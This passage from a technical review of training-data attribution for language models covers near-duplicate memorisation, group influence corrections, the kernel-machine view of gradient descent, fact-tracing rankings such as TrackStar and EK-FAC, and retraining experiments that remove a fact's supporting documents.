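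Still, influence spread over five records is far from diffuse. In a ranking of millions of documents, retrieval would look like a learned rule only if the retrieved text had thousands of near-copies.

### How many near-copies real text has

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much near-copies contribute to memorisation and how common they are. They generated 100-token passages and tossed a coin for each to decide whether to add it, along with altered copies, to the training data. They further pretrained a model on this data and tested how reliably its probabilities revealed which passages it had been trained on. They then found how many exact copies would have produced the same result.

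Shilov and colleagues tested four open models with between 1 and 3 billion parameters. A copy of a passage with 10% of its tokens replaced had at least 0.6 times the effect of an exact copy on memorisation, and a copy with half its tokens replaced had between 0.13 and 0.19 times the effect. For GPT-Neo, they also cut passages into 20-token pieces. The effect was 0.83 times that of an exact copy when they inserted a random token between the pieces, and 0.48 times when they scattered the pieces separately through the training data. A model can therefore memorise much of a passage from documents that never contain it whole. This test shows that a model recognises a passage, not that it can recite it, but they report that near-copies have a similar effect on how closely the model reproduces the text.

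Researchers counted near-copies in SlimPajama, a large pretraining dataset whose creators had already removed duplicate documents. A sequence with 1,000 exact duplicates had, on average, another 3,000 near-copies that differed in about 10% of their tokens, and over 20,000 that differed in about half. If each of the 3,000 has 0.6 times the effect of an exact copy, and the effects add up, together they contribute as much as 1,800 exact copies. A model reciting such a sequence would be drawing on thousands of training sequences, so the influence ranking for that output could look very flat.

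Shilov and colleagues found that this kind of memory depends on shared tokens. Replacement tokens that preserved a passage's meaning helped only slightly more than ones that didn't. But a model can also learn a fact from pages that state it in different words. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) pretrained the *HUBBLE* family of open models, which have 1 or 8 billion parameters, on 100 or 500 billion tokens. They inserted biographies, book passages and test questions into the training data up to 256 times each. In one experiment, they used paraphrases of the biographies instead of exact copies.

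The models trained on paraphrases could supply personal details in response to prompts they hadn't seen. When given only a person's name, the 8-billion-parameter version did better than the equivalent model trained on many exact copies. But models trained on paraphrased questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, failed to answer the original questions.

Wei and colleagues also found that models memorise less from the same number of copies when the corpus is larger. On nearly all their tests, memorisation rose more slowly with repetition in models trained on 500 billion tokens than in those trained on 100 billion. Timing also mattered, as a 1-billion-parameter model given the inserted text only in the first quarter of training had forgotten it by the end.

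These results support Ruis and colleagues' suggestion that a model must see a fact many times to memorise it, although larger models need fewer copies. We should therefore expect diffuse influence when a model recalls a common fact, and treating that influence as a sign of reasoning would be a mistake.

### Scoring documents in groups

Group influence is the effect of adding or removing a set of documents together. Researchers usually estimate it by adding up the documents' individual scores. In the table of copies, the five scores of 0.2 add up to 1.0 nat, but removing all five copies has an effect of 5.0 nats. When the copies are added instead, the sum is too large. The first copy added contributes 3.0 nats, so the sum for five is 15 nats, three times the true effect.

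Adding up the scores of individual documents can also overstate the effect of removing them together. Suppose one page names the composer of an anthem and another gives her birthplace. A model needs both facts to say where the anthem's composer was born, so removing either page leaves it unable to answer. Each page's score therefore equals the full effect of removing both, and the two scores add up to twice that effect.

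Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction for each pair of documents. Let uᵢ = H⁻¹∇L(xᵢ, θ), so that removing document i changes the weights by about uᵢ/N. Let f be the model's loss on the answer, and let H_f be the matrix of its second derivatives. The estimated effect of removing a set of documents on f is then

(1/N) Σᵢ ∇fᵀuᵢ + (1/2N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢᵀH_f uⱼ

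The first part is the usual sum of individual influences. The second has a term for each pair of documents. When f curves upwards, that term is positive if the two documents push the weights in directions with similar effects on the answer. For m identical copies of a document, the first part is proportional to m and the second to m².

In the table, removing one copy raises the loss by 0.2 nats and removing two raises it by 0.5, which fits the formula 0.15m + 0.05m². For all five copies, the formula gives 2.0 nats, which is closer to the true 5.0 than the 1.0 from adding up the individual scores, but still well below it. Such corrections are accurate only for fairly small changes, so they can't fully describe the effect of removing every source of a fact.

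Heo and colleagues tested their method by retraining small models, which classified images or predicted quantities, without groups of similar examples. They then compared the predicted effects of removing each group with the real ones. For all six combinations of dataset and model, their method had the highest rank correlation with the retraining results, up to 0.67 higher than the plain sum. On the harder combinations, the plain sum had almost no correlation with those results.

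They did not run this test on a language model, but they used the method to choose fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B. From about 270,000 examples, they selected the 13,534 with the highest individual influence on a set of mathematics problems. The resulting model solved 19% of GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, while a model trained on randomly chosen examples solved 47%. When the selection included the correction for pairs, the model solved 53%. The most influential examples apparently repeated much of the same content, so the model learned little from training on all of them.

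*Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a group's total influence can also hide disagreement within the group. A total near zero may mean that none of the documents matter or that large positive and negative influences cancel. If ten pages give one height for a mountain and ten give another, their net influence on the answer could be almost zero even though the model depends heavily on the first ten. Choi and colleagues divide a group into clusters with similar effects and adjust each cluster's weight. This predicted changes in small classifiers better than the plain sum did, but they tested the predictions against the proximal Bregman response, not against retraining.

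### Concentrated influence from a stated rule

Conversely, influence could be concentrated even when a model applies a rule. Suppose three documents in a corpus define an operation, a ⊕ b = 2a + b, and no others mention it. When asked for 17 ⊕ 5, the model answers 39. No document contains that sum, so the model must have applied the definition to new numbers. But it could have learned the definition only from those three documents, so they should stand out in the influence ranking. The same could happen with an unusual chess notation or a function in a little-used programming library.

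A single ranking for the whole reply would probably mix concentrated and diffuse influence. Writing 2 × 17 + 5 depends on the three documents, while working out that this is 39 depends on arithmetic the model could have learned almost anywhere in its training data.

The model may have retrieved the definition before using it, much as ARC Prize describes models retrieving stored programs. In that case, concentrated influence would show only where the rule came from, not whether the model had also stored the answer.

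It isn't clear how often models learn a rule from so few documents. In *Train Once, Answer All*, a model learned a procedure from synthetic mathematics problems that made up less than a thousandth of the pretraining data, but that is still far more than three documents. The Hubble results suggest that models memorise examples more easily than they generalise from them. Wei and colleagues inserted questions from several benchmarks into the training data, and for three of the benchmarks, a single copy improved accuracy on the inserted questions. But the models mostly did no better on other questions from the same benchmarks, and on those from WinoGrande, a test of understanding ambiguous sentences, they did worse. The inserted questions were examples of a task, not statements of a rule, so the results don't rule out the ⊕ case, though they make it seem less likely to be common.

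Concentrated influence also doesn't guarantee that a model can recite the document responsible. Meeus and colleagues' unique records had by far the most concentrated influence, yet the model reproduced them very poorly. When asked at what age the American footballer Brett Favre retired, its answer described a made-up announcement in October 2008, although the training record dates his retirement to January 2011. That experiment measured influence on the text of the record, whereas Grosse and colleagues and Ruis and colleagues measured influence on text the model wrote, so their rankings have less of this problem.

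Concentrated influence seems to be better evidence of retrieval than diffuse influence is of a rule. Suppose a model recalls half its answers and works out the other half with rules, and that influence is concentrated for 40% of the recalled answers, mostly rare facts, and for 10% of the rule-based answers. An answer with concentrated influence then has an 80% chance of being recalled. One with diffuse influence has a 40% chance, not much lower than the initial 50%. These percentages are invented, but the asymmetry remains as long as models recall many common facts and seldom learn rules from only a few documents.

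### Is every answer a weighted sum of training examples?

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, challenges the distinction more fundamentally. A kernel machine compares a new input with each training example, using a similarity function called a kernel. It then predicts by adding up the examples' contributions, giving more weight to similar ones. Domingos says such a method "simply memorizes the data and uses it directly for prediction", and he argues that neural networks do much the same, whatever their design.

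Let y(x) be a model's output for a new input x, and y(xᵢ) its output for training example i. The proof tracks how y(x) changes during training.

1. At each step, gradient descent changes the weights by −ε times the gradient of the total loss. That gradient is a sum over the training examples, so each example contributes its own small change to the weights.
2. The change in y(x) is therefore also a sum over the examples. Example i contributes −ε L′ᵢ ∇y(x)·∇y(xᵢ), where L′ᵢ is the slope of the example's loss with respect to its output. The dot product is large when the same changes to the weights would affect both outputs.
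3. Adding up all the steps gives the trained model's output as the untrained model's output plus a total contribution from each example.

For infinitesimally small steps, Domingos writes the result as y(x) = b + Σᵢ aᵢK(x, xᵢ). The term b is the untrained model's output, and the kernel K adds up the dot products over training. The coefficient aᵢ is the average of −L′ᵢ over training, weighted by the dot product at each moment.

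If the theorem is right, an exact accounting of training would divide every answer into contributions from individual documents, whether the model had learned a rule or memorised its answers. For example, a model with a single weight, y = wx, starts at w = 0 and trains with squared-error loss on two examples, 1 → 2 and 2 → 4. It ends up with w = 2. The second example's gradient is four times as large as the first's throughout training, so the second contributes 1.6 of the final weight and the first contributes 0.4. For an input of 10, the model outputs 20, of which 4 comes from the first example and 16 from the second.

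A model that is only a lookup table has a separate weight for each possible input, all starting at zero. After training on the same examples, it outputs 4 for an input of 2, entirely because of the second example, and 0 for an input of 10. Domingos's formula describes both models exactly, although the lookup table has stored two answers and the other model has learned to double numbers.

The two models do differ in how many inputs each training example affects. In the doubling model, the examples contribute to every non-zero output in a ratio of 1 to 4. In the lookup table, each example contributes only to the output for its own input.

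Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, object that the weights aᵢ are hard to interpret because they depend on the new input, whereas an ordinary kernel machine has one fixed weight per example. Domingos acknowledges this difference but considers the weights similar enough in role. Courtois and colleagues conclude that, strictly speaking, the proof shows only that the output's rate of change during training has the form of a kernel machine.

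They also extend the theorem to steps of finite size, which adds an error that can grow with the sum of the squared step sizes. Domingos gives 0.001 as a typical step size. The squares of a million such steps add up to 1, so small steps alone don't guarantee a small error. Developers also usually train large networks with more elaborate methods than plain gradient descent. Domingos thinks a similar theorem probably holds for these methods, but doesn't prove it.

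These objections limit the theorem's precision. A stronger objection to reading it as proof of memorisation is that the kernel depends on the model's gradients, which change as the model learns. Domingos himself notes that two inputs can be far apart and still have similar gradients, such as two distant peaks of a sine wave. Two slope questions with different numbers could also count as similar because the model processes them in the same way. A model that compares questions by the procedure they require has already learned much of that procedure.

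Domingos claims that networks should do badly on inputs far from their training examples, which researchers can test. Courtois and colleagues found that small networks could solve very simple tasks perfectly, but on a harder task, recovering a shape from its boundary, they failed on shapes too different from those in training. This supports Domingos's view of the harder task, but the evidence comes from testing the networks on new inputs. Knowing that their outputs could be divided among the training examples would not have shown where they would fail.

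### Which pattern is the best evidence?

Of the three claims about influence, the one about sharing across questions best distinguishes a learned rule from retrieval. The size and spread of influence depend heavily on how often the corpus repeats something. Copying a page about Everest a thousand times reduces the influence of each copy and flattens the ranking, but it doesn't make the page any more useful for naming the capital of Peru. In the ⊕ case, influence is concentrated on three documents, but those documents matter for every ⊕ question. Judging by spread would wrongly suggest a rule for Everest and retrieval for ⊕, while judging by sharing gives the right mechanism in both cases. The Hubble results fit this too, since memorising some benchmark questions rarely helped with the rest.

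Two answers can depend on the same documents even when the model isn't applying a rule to both. Ruis and colleagues found that a common layout can cause this overlap. A list of the world's capitals would also influence the answer to every question about a capital, even if the model recalled each capital separately. Overlap is stronger evidence of a rule when the questions use randomly chosen numbers, because no page is then likely to contain the answers to several of them.

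Spread would also be better evidence if researchers merged near-duplicates before measuring it. Suppose a model recalls a fact from 1,000 near-copies of a page, each with the same influence. The effective number of documents is 1,000, but merging the copies reduces it to 1. If the model learned a rule from 1,000 different worked examples, the number would still be 1,000 after merging. Researchers should measure each merged group's influence by removing all its members together, or estimate it with a method that includes interactions, because adding up the members' separate scores could make the group look unimportant.

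The result depends on what counts as a near-duplicate. If researchers merge only exact copies, they will miss the altered copies that Shilov and colleagues found to be common and influential. If they merge every page that explains slopes, a learned rule will look as concentrated as a memorised fact. A reasonable compromise would be to merge pages that state the same answer to the question, and to set those groups before looking at the influence scores.

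When influence is concentrated, researchers can read the top-ranked documents to see whether they contain the answer or only the method, and then change the numbers in the question. If the model also answers 54 for 23 ⊕ 8, and the same three definitions rank highest, it has almost certainly learned the rule. If it gets the new question wrong, or if a different page containing the answer ranks highest for each new question, retrieval is more likely.

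## Do the rankings find the documents that produced the answer?

Merging near-duplicates and reading the top-ranked documents only help if the documents that influenced the answer are near the top. If a method gives low scores to pages the model has memorised, the influence on a recalled fact will look diffuse, and researchers could mistake recall for the use of a learned rule. A method that favours pages with large gradients, whatever they are about, will make almost any answer look concentrated, which researchers could read as retrieval.

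Checking for such errors requires some independent knowledge of which documents matter. Such knowledge is easiest to get for facts, because researchers can search for the pages that state a fact, withhold those pages from training, or invent a fact and write every document that mentions it.

### Stating a fact and moving a prediction

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on English C4, a public collection of web text with 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens. They then ranked every passage for each of 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located. Their method, TrackStar, works as follows:

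1. Compute the gradient of the loss on a passage for nearly all of the model's weights.
2. Divide each component by its typical size during training, so that a few habitually large components don't dominate.
3. Compress the result to 65,536 numbers by random projection. The compressed gradients for all of C4 take up 87 terabytes, but researchers can reuse them for any later query.
4. Correct for curvature, and shrink about 1,000 directions that the test questions have in common.
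5. Scale each vector to length 1 and take the dot product of the passage's vector with the query's. The score is then a cosine similarity between −1 and 1.

Chang and colleagues added the second part of step 4 because passages that merely resembled the questions' template kept ranking highly. With an ordinary curvature correction, two questions may therefore share influential documents only because they share a template. TrackStar reduces shared influence by design, so it would be a poor test of whether questions share a procedure.

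To judge the rankings, Chang and colleagues first used another language model to check whether the top passages stated the fact. That model was wrong about one time in eight. They scored the rankings partly by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a supporting passage always comes first and 0.5 if the highest-ranked one is always second. They also took one extra training step on each of the top ten passages, starting from the finished model each time, and measured how much the right answer's probability changed.

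| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11% |
| TrackStar without step 4 | 0.252 | 39.3% | +1.95% |
| TrackStar without step 4 or scaling to length 1 | 0.003 | 1.5% | +0.04% |

BM25 is better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, because those passages usually contain the names in the question and the answer. But training on TrackStar's passages raises the answer's probability more than twice as much as training on BM25's. In a separate test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, the sentences TrackStar chose had more effect than those labelled as stating the fact (+0.90% against +0.52%).

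Many of TrackStar's top passages support a guess at the answer rather than state it. For the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor who writes on Ethiopian human rights. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model may have no information about Shumye, and that its answer, Addis Ababa, may be a guess based on his name. For a Dutchman's native language, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. Other results were plainly wrong, such as a comics podcast for the city where Cadillac was founded. For facts whose two names appeared together in 100 to 1,000 passages, close to 40% of the top ten passages stated the fact, and another 40% matched at least part of one name.

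A model can therefore answer a factual question correctly without recalling the fact. If it guesses Addis Ababa from thousands of pages with Ethiopian names, diffuse influence accurately describes where the answer came from.

However, the extra training step is a biased test of what the model learned from a passage. It measures how one more reading changes the finished model, which is close to what TrackStar estimates. A passage that taught the model a fact may have no further effect. The results support this explanation, because TrackStar's relative advantage was larger when the model already answered correctly. Its sentences then had 2.2 times the effect of the labelled ones (+0.69% against +0.32%), compared with 1.3 times when the model answered incorrectly (+1.42% against +1.10%).

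Chang and colleagues also found fewer supporting passages in the rankings for the most common facts, those with at least 10,000 mentions. They attributed this partly to badly formed questions and partly to saturation, meaning that the model learned these facts early and their gradients had shrunk by the end of training.

As models grew and trained for longer, more of the top-ranked passages stated the fact, which is encouraging for using the method on larger models. But the study can't show whether the method works equally well for facts and reasoning, because the 8-billion-parameter model solved only 9.7% of simple sums.

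Results from a small test may not hold for a full corpus. TRAK, an older method that also compresses gradients, had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 when the supporting sentences were mixed with 300 others. Its score fell to 0.001 when it ranked all 19.6 million sentences.

### Withholding the evidence

A more direct check is to train a second model without the sentences that support a fact. *Under the Influence* did this with small GPT-2-style models, using a benchmark of facts that relate two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. A fact counted as known only if the model ranked the right answer above all the alternatives in three different wordings.

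For each fact the first model knew, the researchers removed every sentence they could find that named both entities, along with sentences that named only one if that name was fairly rare. They tested the rankings on facts that the first model knew and the second did not, since the removed sentences had presumably taught the first model those facts.

Each ranking covered a sample of 5 million sentences, to which the researchers added all the removed sentences for the fact in question. The decisive sentences should therefore have been available to find, which was not guaranteed in the Cohere study. Sentences naming both entities still made up at most 26% of the top ten for a model trained on Wikipedia, and at most 35%, the limit mentioned earlier, for a model trained on openly licensed text. Random choice would have found almost none, so the rankings do contain information about the source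 of a fact, but most of the top-ranked sentences did not name both entities.

The researchers examined the top ten Wikipedia sentences from K-FAC, an earlier method related to EK-FAC. Only 19% named both entities, while 66% named just one. Some of these sentences may have helped, because a model that reads "Paris" often is more likely to answer "Paris". But 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute this to scaling gradients to length 1. The name accounts for much of the gradient in such a short fragment, so scaling gives a single mention a lot of weight.

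Rankings for grammatical patterns were not always better than those for facts, so it is too simple to say that influence functions find rules but miss facts. Precision was 86% for phrases such as "there are few", as mentioned earlier, but reached only 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". Many of the other top sentences for reflexive pronouns contained related constructions, such as "his knee" instead of "himself".

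Removing the sentences lowered accuracy by only 3.7 points for the openly licensed text and 3.2 for Wikipedia, among facts whose entities appeared together at least ten times. These are net changes, and the gains and losses behind them were each much larger. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, except for the numbers of facts lost, which the researchers report.

| | Openly licensed text | Wikipedia |
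|---|---|---|
| Facts tested | 601 | 3,221 |
| Known by the full model | about 113 | about 660 |
| Of these, lost by the filtered model | 52 | 261 |
| Gained by the filtered model | about 30 | about 158 |
| Net loss | about 22 | about 103 |

The filtered models missed 40% or more of the facts that the full models got right. They also got some facts right that the full models missed, which *Under the Influence* attributes to the test's fixed answer choices. With most mentions of Warsaw removed from its training data, a model is less likely to choose Warsaw as the capital of the Czech Republic and may choose Prague instead.

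Chance is another possible cause. The full and filtered models started with the same weights but were trained on their data in different orders, and the researchers trained only one of each. If a different order can turn some wrong answers into right ones, it can also do the reverse. Some of the 261 facts may therefore have been lost for reasons unrelated to the removed sentences. In that case, the rankings are somewhat better than a precision of 26% suggests, because no method could trace those facts to sentences the model hadn't learned them from.

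### Why memorised text scores low

When a fact is invented, researchers can know every document the model could have learned it from. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned the open model Qwen3.5-4B on documents about 50 made-up functions, each of which returns its own made-up value whatever the input. They varied the number of documents per function from 1 to 50 and used different formats, such as tutorials and test files. The test questions used inputs and wording that appeared in none of these documents.

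The measure is recall, the share of a function's N documents that appear in the top N places of the ranking. A random ranking would score 0.02. BM25 scored 1.00 throughout because each function had a unique name.

| Documents per fact | Times the model read each document | TRAK | TRAK with less compression | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 40 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
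| 10 | 20 | 0.24 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 7 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 4 | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.45 |

Repeated facts were harder to trace, but as the number of documents stating a fact rose, the model also read each document fewer times. The researchers kept the total roughly constant, at about 200 statements read per fact. Compressing the gradients also explains much of TRAK's drop in recall. When TRAK kept 126,976 numbers per gradient instead of 4,000, its recall fell only to 0.51.

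Yu and colleagues trace much of the problem to the loss function. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the next token of a document. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −ln p, and its gradient is −∇p/p. They compare it with the negative log-odds, −ln[p/(1 − p)], which has this gradient:

−∇p/p − ∇p/(1 − p) = −∇p/[p(1 − p)]

The two gradients point in the same direction, but the cross-entropy gradient is (1 − p) times as long. The log-odds gradient has a length between 1 and about 1.4 with respect to the scores that the model converts into probabilities, however certain the model is. The cross-entropy gradient therefore almost vanishes when p is close to 1. At a probability of 99%, the factor 1 − p is 0.01, one fiftieth of its value at 50%.

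A document's score adds up contributions from all its tokens, so irrelevant tokens can outweigh the key token, the one that states the fact. Suppose a page has 200 tokens. With log-odds gradients, the key token contributes 1 to the score, and the other 199 contribute 0.01 each with random signs, which typically add up to about 0.14. If the model predicts the key token with 99.9% probability and the others with 50%, then with cross-entropy gradients the key token contributes only 0.001, while the others typically add up to 0.07, or 70 times as much.

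Correcting for curvature should undo some of this, because the loss is also flatter where the model is certain. Suppose a single weight controls only the log-odds of the key token, which appears in n of N documents and to which the model gives probability p. The gradient is proportional to 1 − p and the curvature to (n/N)p(1 − p), so 1 − p cancels when we divide the gradient by the curvature. But damping adds a constant λ to the curvature. When the curvature is much smaller than λ, the result is about (1 − p)/λ, which again shrinks as the model becomes certain.

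This may help explain why EK-FAC, which Yu and colleagues ran with almost no damping, did much better than a plain dot product of gradients, whose recall never rose above 0.12. Grosse and colleagues used much heavier damping, so their rankings may be more vulnerable.

The completion's gradient contains the same factor, but this has little effect on the comparison between documents, since it scales all their scores equally if the answer is a single token. Dividing by the completion's −ln p, measured in nats, also roughly cancels the factor, because −ln p is close to 1 − p when p is near 1. Neither corrects for the factor in the documents' gradients.

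The factor correctly reflects how little a model would learn from one more copy of the page if it already predicts the key token with 99.9% probability. But a low score doesn't rule out that the model originally learned the fact from that page.

### A remedy and its limits

Yu and colleagues propose calculating document gradients from the log-odds and scoring each document by the average of its ten highest-scoring tokens. Their hardest test of the dot product had 50 documents per function and an equal number of one-line distractors, which copied the form of the question but named a different function. Recall was 0.01 without either change, 0.35 with log-odds alone, 0.30 with the top ten tokens alone, and 1.00 with both. Across six methods and all their tasks, the two changes together raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points.

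The distractors also exposed a bias towards short documents. The distractors had about 12 tokens each, while the real documents had about 240. Averaging over a document's tokens divides its score by its length, so one relevant token counts for far more in a short document. When the researchers used log-odds but summed the token scores instead of averaging them, the dot product's mean recall on this task rose from 0.05 to 0.85.

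The remedy worked less well for documents that teach a rule. In a second task, the model learned to assign objects to one of two queues based on one of their properties, and was tested on new objects with new combinations of properties. EK-FAC's average recall rose from 0.19 to 0.55 with both changes. In one example, switching from cross-entropy to log-odds changed the highest-scoring tokens from object names to the words for the correct queue, and the document rose from 1,499th place out of 1,500 to 12th.

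These tests involved at most a few thousand documents, and TRAK's failure on Wikipedia shows that good results at that scale may not carry over to millions. The models had also been trained on their documents many times and lost a lot of general knowledge in the process. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, the fine-tuned models that Yu and colleagues tested scored between 20% and 34%, down from 50% before fine-tuning. Such models likely assign unusually high probability to their training text. In pretraining, which uses most pages only once, the factor may matter mainly for facts that many pages repeat.

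The new scores, like scores divided by the length of the gradient, don't give an influence in nats or a share of the total. The remedy makes documents easier to find, but it doesn't measure how concentrated influence is.

### Retraining and the luck of the seed

Yu and colleagues also tested the rankings on real facts from Wikipedia. They trained mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter model, on about 1.6 million fill-in-the-blank examples and chose 50 facts the model had learned from these examples. According to the dataset's labels, 11,522 of the examples stated one of these facts. For each method, they removed the same number of top-ranked examples and retrained the model.

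| Examples removed | Share of supporting examples removed | Fall in accuracy on the 50 facts | Fall on other facts of the same types |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labelled supporting examples | 100% | 9 points | 1 point |
| BM25's choices | 76% | 15 points | 2 points |
| TRAK's choices | 13% | 8 points | 4 points |
| TRAK's choices with log-odds | 24% | 40 points | 12 points |
| EK-FAC's choices | 17% | 30 points | 11 points |
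| EK-FAC's choices with log-odds | 27% | 44 points | 15 points |

Removing every labelled example lowered the score by only 9 points, equivalent to four or five facts. Removing the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest lowered it by more than three times as much, although they included fewer than a fifth of the labelled examples. A page can therefore affect an answer without stating it. This supports the conclusion of Chang and colleagues with a stronger test than one extra training step.

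But the table doesn't rule out that the model learned from statements of the facts. An automatic process produced the labels, and it may have missed other examples that stated the same facts. The model initially answered these 50 questions incorrectly, but after pretraining it may have needed only a little more training to get them right.

Removing the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest also worsened the model's recall of other facts of the same types. Yu and colleagues infer that some of these examples teach the general pattern of an answer. For example, a sentence about someone else's native language could help the model learn that the blank needs the name of a language. Such an example would influence answers about more than one person, even if the model recalled each person's language separately.

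The original model answered all 50 questions correctly. When Yu and colleagues retrained it without removing anything, it answered between 80% and 92% correctly, depending on the seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. On average, the model lost seven facts from a change of seed alone. They therefore measured every fall in accuracy against these retrained models. If the Wikipedia models in *Under the Influence* were equally unstable, they would have lost about 90 of the 660 known facts even with no filtering.

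*Under the Influence* cites 2025 work by Mlodozeniec and colleagues as showing that leave-one-out effects are highly sensitive to this randomness. This makes the effect of a single document hard to measure. Suppose removing a page lowers an answer's log-probability by 0.01 nats, while the log-probability varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats. Even if researchers trained 800 models with the page and 800 without it, the standard error of the estimated effect would be 0.005 nats, half the size of the effect itself.

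The seed also affects what a ranking means. If five pages state a fact, the page the model is trained on last might have the most influence, and another run could put a different page last. Over many runs, the five pages would have about the same average influence. The rankings of Grosse and colleagues and of Ruis and colleagues each describe one finished model, so they may look more concentrated than an average over possible training runs. This is a problem if researchers want to draw conclusions about how models of that kind use such data, but not if they only want to explain that particular model.

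### Following the training run

Two methods come closer to the effect of retraining by using information from the training run itself. Bae and colleagues introduced SOURCE in 2024. It divides training into segments and estimates how far a document's gradient would have moved the weights in each. An influence function divides each component of the gradient by its curvature, μ. As Yu and colleagues write it, SOURCE multiplies the component by the following factor, where η is the step size and T is the number of steps in the segment:

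[1 − (1 − ημ)ᵀ]/μ

Suppose η is 0.001 and T is 1,000. With a curvature of 10, the factor is 0.1, the same as dividing 1 by the curvature. As the curvature approaches zero, 1 divided by the curvature grows without limit, but SOURCE's factor approaches ηT, which is 1. A document can move the weights in a flat direction only as far as the training steps allow, so SOURCE needs no damping constant.

In Yu and colleagues' test with invented functions, a simplified version of SOURCE had an average recall of 0.23, compared with 0.59 for EK-FAC. With log-odds gradients, SOURCE's recall rose to 1.00. Using earlier snapshots of the model should help, since a document's gradient is larger before the model has memorised it. But when there was one document per function, the model had already trained on each document 25 times by the first of the eight snapshots.

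SOURCE also needs more computation, because it uses gradients and curvature at every snapshot. Even with heavily compressed gradients, scoring 500 documents took 2.8 hours on one A100 GPU, about as long as EK-FAC took with full gradients.

The other method is MAGIC, whose estimates came much closer to the results of retraining than EK-FAC's did in Quirke and colleagues' test. *Under the Influence* left out both SOURCE and MAGIC because they are hard to scale to many queries. More accurate estimates would not solve the problem of repetition, because each of several interchangeable pages really does have little influence on its own.

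### What the errors do to measured spread

The errors do not all push in the same direction.

| Source of error | Documents affected | Likely effect on measured influence |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty about memorised text | Pages that state well-known facts score too low | Recall looks diffuse |
| Repetition | Each page that states the fact scores low, and irrelevant pages overtake it | Recall looks diffuse and unsupported |
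| Sampling | Rare pages are missing | Recall of obscure facts looks diffuse |
| Large gradients | Long or repetitive pages score too high | Any answer can look concentrated |
| Scaling gradients to length 1 | Short fragments rise and extreme scores disappear | The ranking becomes flatter, with fragments near the top |

Certainty can have a large effect. In the earlier query B example, the top ten of 1,000 documents held 34% of the influence, and the effective number of documents was about 85. If those ten state a fact that the model has memorised, and their scores fall to a tenth of their previous values, they hold only 5% of the influence. The effective number then rises to about 870, even though the model may still have learned the fact from those ten documents.

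Sampling would miss many sources even in a corpus as small as C4. If ten of its passages state a fact, a sample of 5 million passages has only about a 13% chance of including any of them.

These errors could also explain the flat factual rankings that Ruis and colleagues found in their larger model. That model probably predicts the text of factual pages with more certainty, which would lower their scores. Pages about slopes each contain different numbers, so the model may be less certain of them and their gradients may stay larger. The rankings could then be steeper for reasoning even if the model recalled its facts from only a few pages.

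The lower influence per nat for reasoning is harder to attribute to missing pages and low scores for memorised text. These errors should mainly reduce the influence measured for facts, so correcting them would probably widen the gap between facts and reasoning.

However, the errors weaken one argument against retrieval in arithmetic. Ruis and colleagues point out that their sample contained answers to individual steps, such as "4+5=9", and that many of these pages had little influence. But a capable model will be almost certain that 9 follows "4+5=", so the gradient for that token will be close to zero. The page would therefore get a low score for that step whether the model had memorised the sum or learned to add.

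## What happens to an answer when its supporting documents are removed?

An influence score can be low because a model has learned a page too well, or because many other pages contain the same information. Researchers can avoid both problems by removing every page that could supply an answer and retraining the model. The retrained model should fail to give the answer if the original recalled it from those pages. If the original applied a rule it had learned from other text, the retrained model can learn the same rule and should still answer correctly. Researchers only have to check whether the answer is right, so they don't need to approximate curvature, and it doesn't matter how many pages the influence was spread over.

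The retrained model is a different model and may produce the same answer in a different way. One trained on "7 − 4 = 3" may recall it, while one trained without it may have to learn to subtract. A correct answer after removal therefore shows that the remaining text is enough to produce it, but not how the original model did. Losing the answer doesn't show that the original model had stored it, either. Without the three documents that define ⊕, a model couldn't work out 17 ⊕ 5, but the original may have computed 39 from the definition.

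Indirect evidence may also remain in the corpus. A filter that deletes every sentence containing both "Everest" and "29,029" will miss a page that names the mountain in one sentence and gives its height in the next. A model trained on the filtered corpus can therefore still recall a fact that researchers believe they have removed.

### Facts

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, avoided the cost of full retraining by repeating short stretches of pretraining on altered text. They used the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, because its developers publish the training data in order along with snapshots of the model. For simple facts that link two names, such as France and Paris, the procedure was as follows:

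1. Choose facts that the model first gets right at a particular snapshot and still gets right much later in training.
2. In the text the model read just before that snapshot, find the documents that contain both names.
3. Replace them with unrelated documents from the next stretch of training.
4. Return to the previous snapshot, train on the altered text and test the model on the chosen facts.

When Nadkarni and colleagues replaced the documents containing both names, the model learned fewer of the facts, but its accuracy was still 31 to 67 percentage points higher than always guessing the most common answer. That advantage disappeared when they replaced every document containing either name. This required replacing 17% to 44% of the documents, compared with at most 5% for those containing both names. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in either case.

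They also tried the reverse, moving documents that contained both names to an earlier point in training. The model then learned many, but not all, of the facts early, even though in the original run it had learned every one by the next snapshot.

The facts that survived don't suggest that the model derived them by a rule, because it had already trained for at least 1,500 steps on unaltered text, some of which probably stated the same facts. The larger loss when the researchers removed every mention is also hard to interpret, because a model that hasn't recently trained on the word "Paris" may be less likely to give it as an answer, regardless of what it has learned about France.

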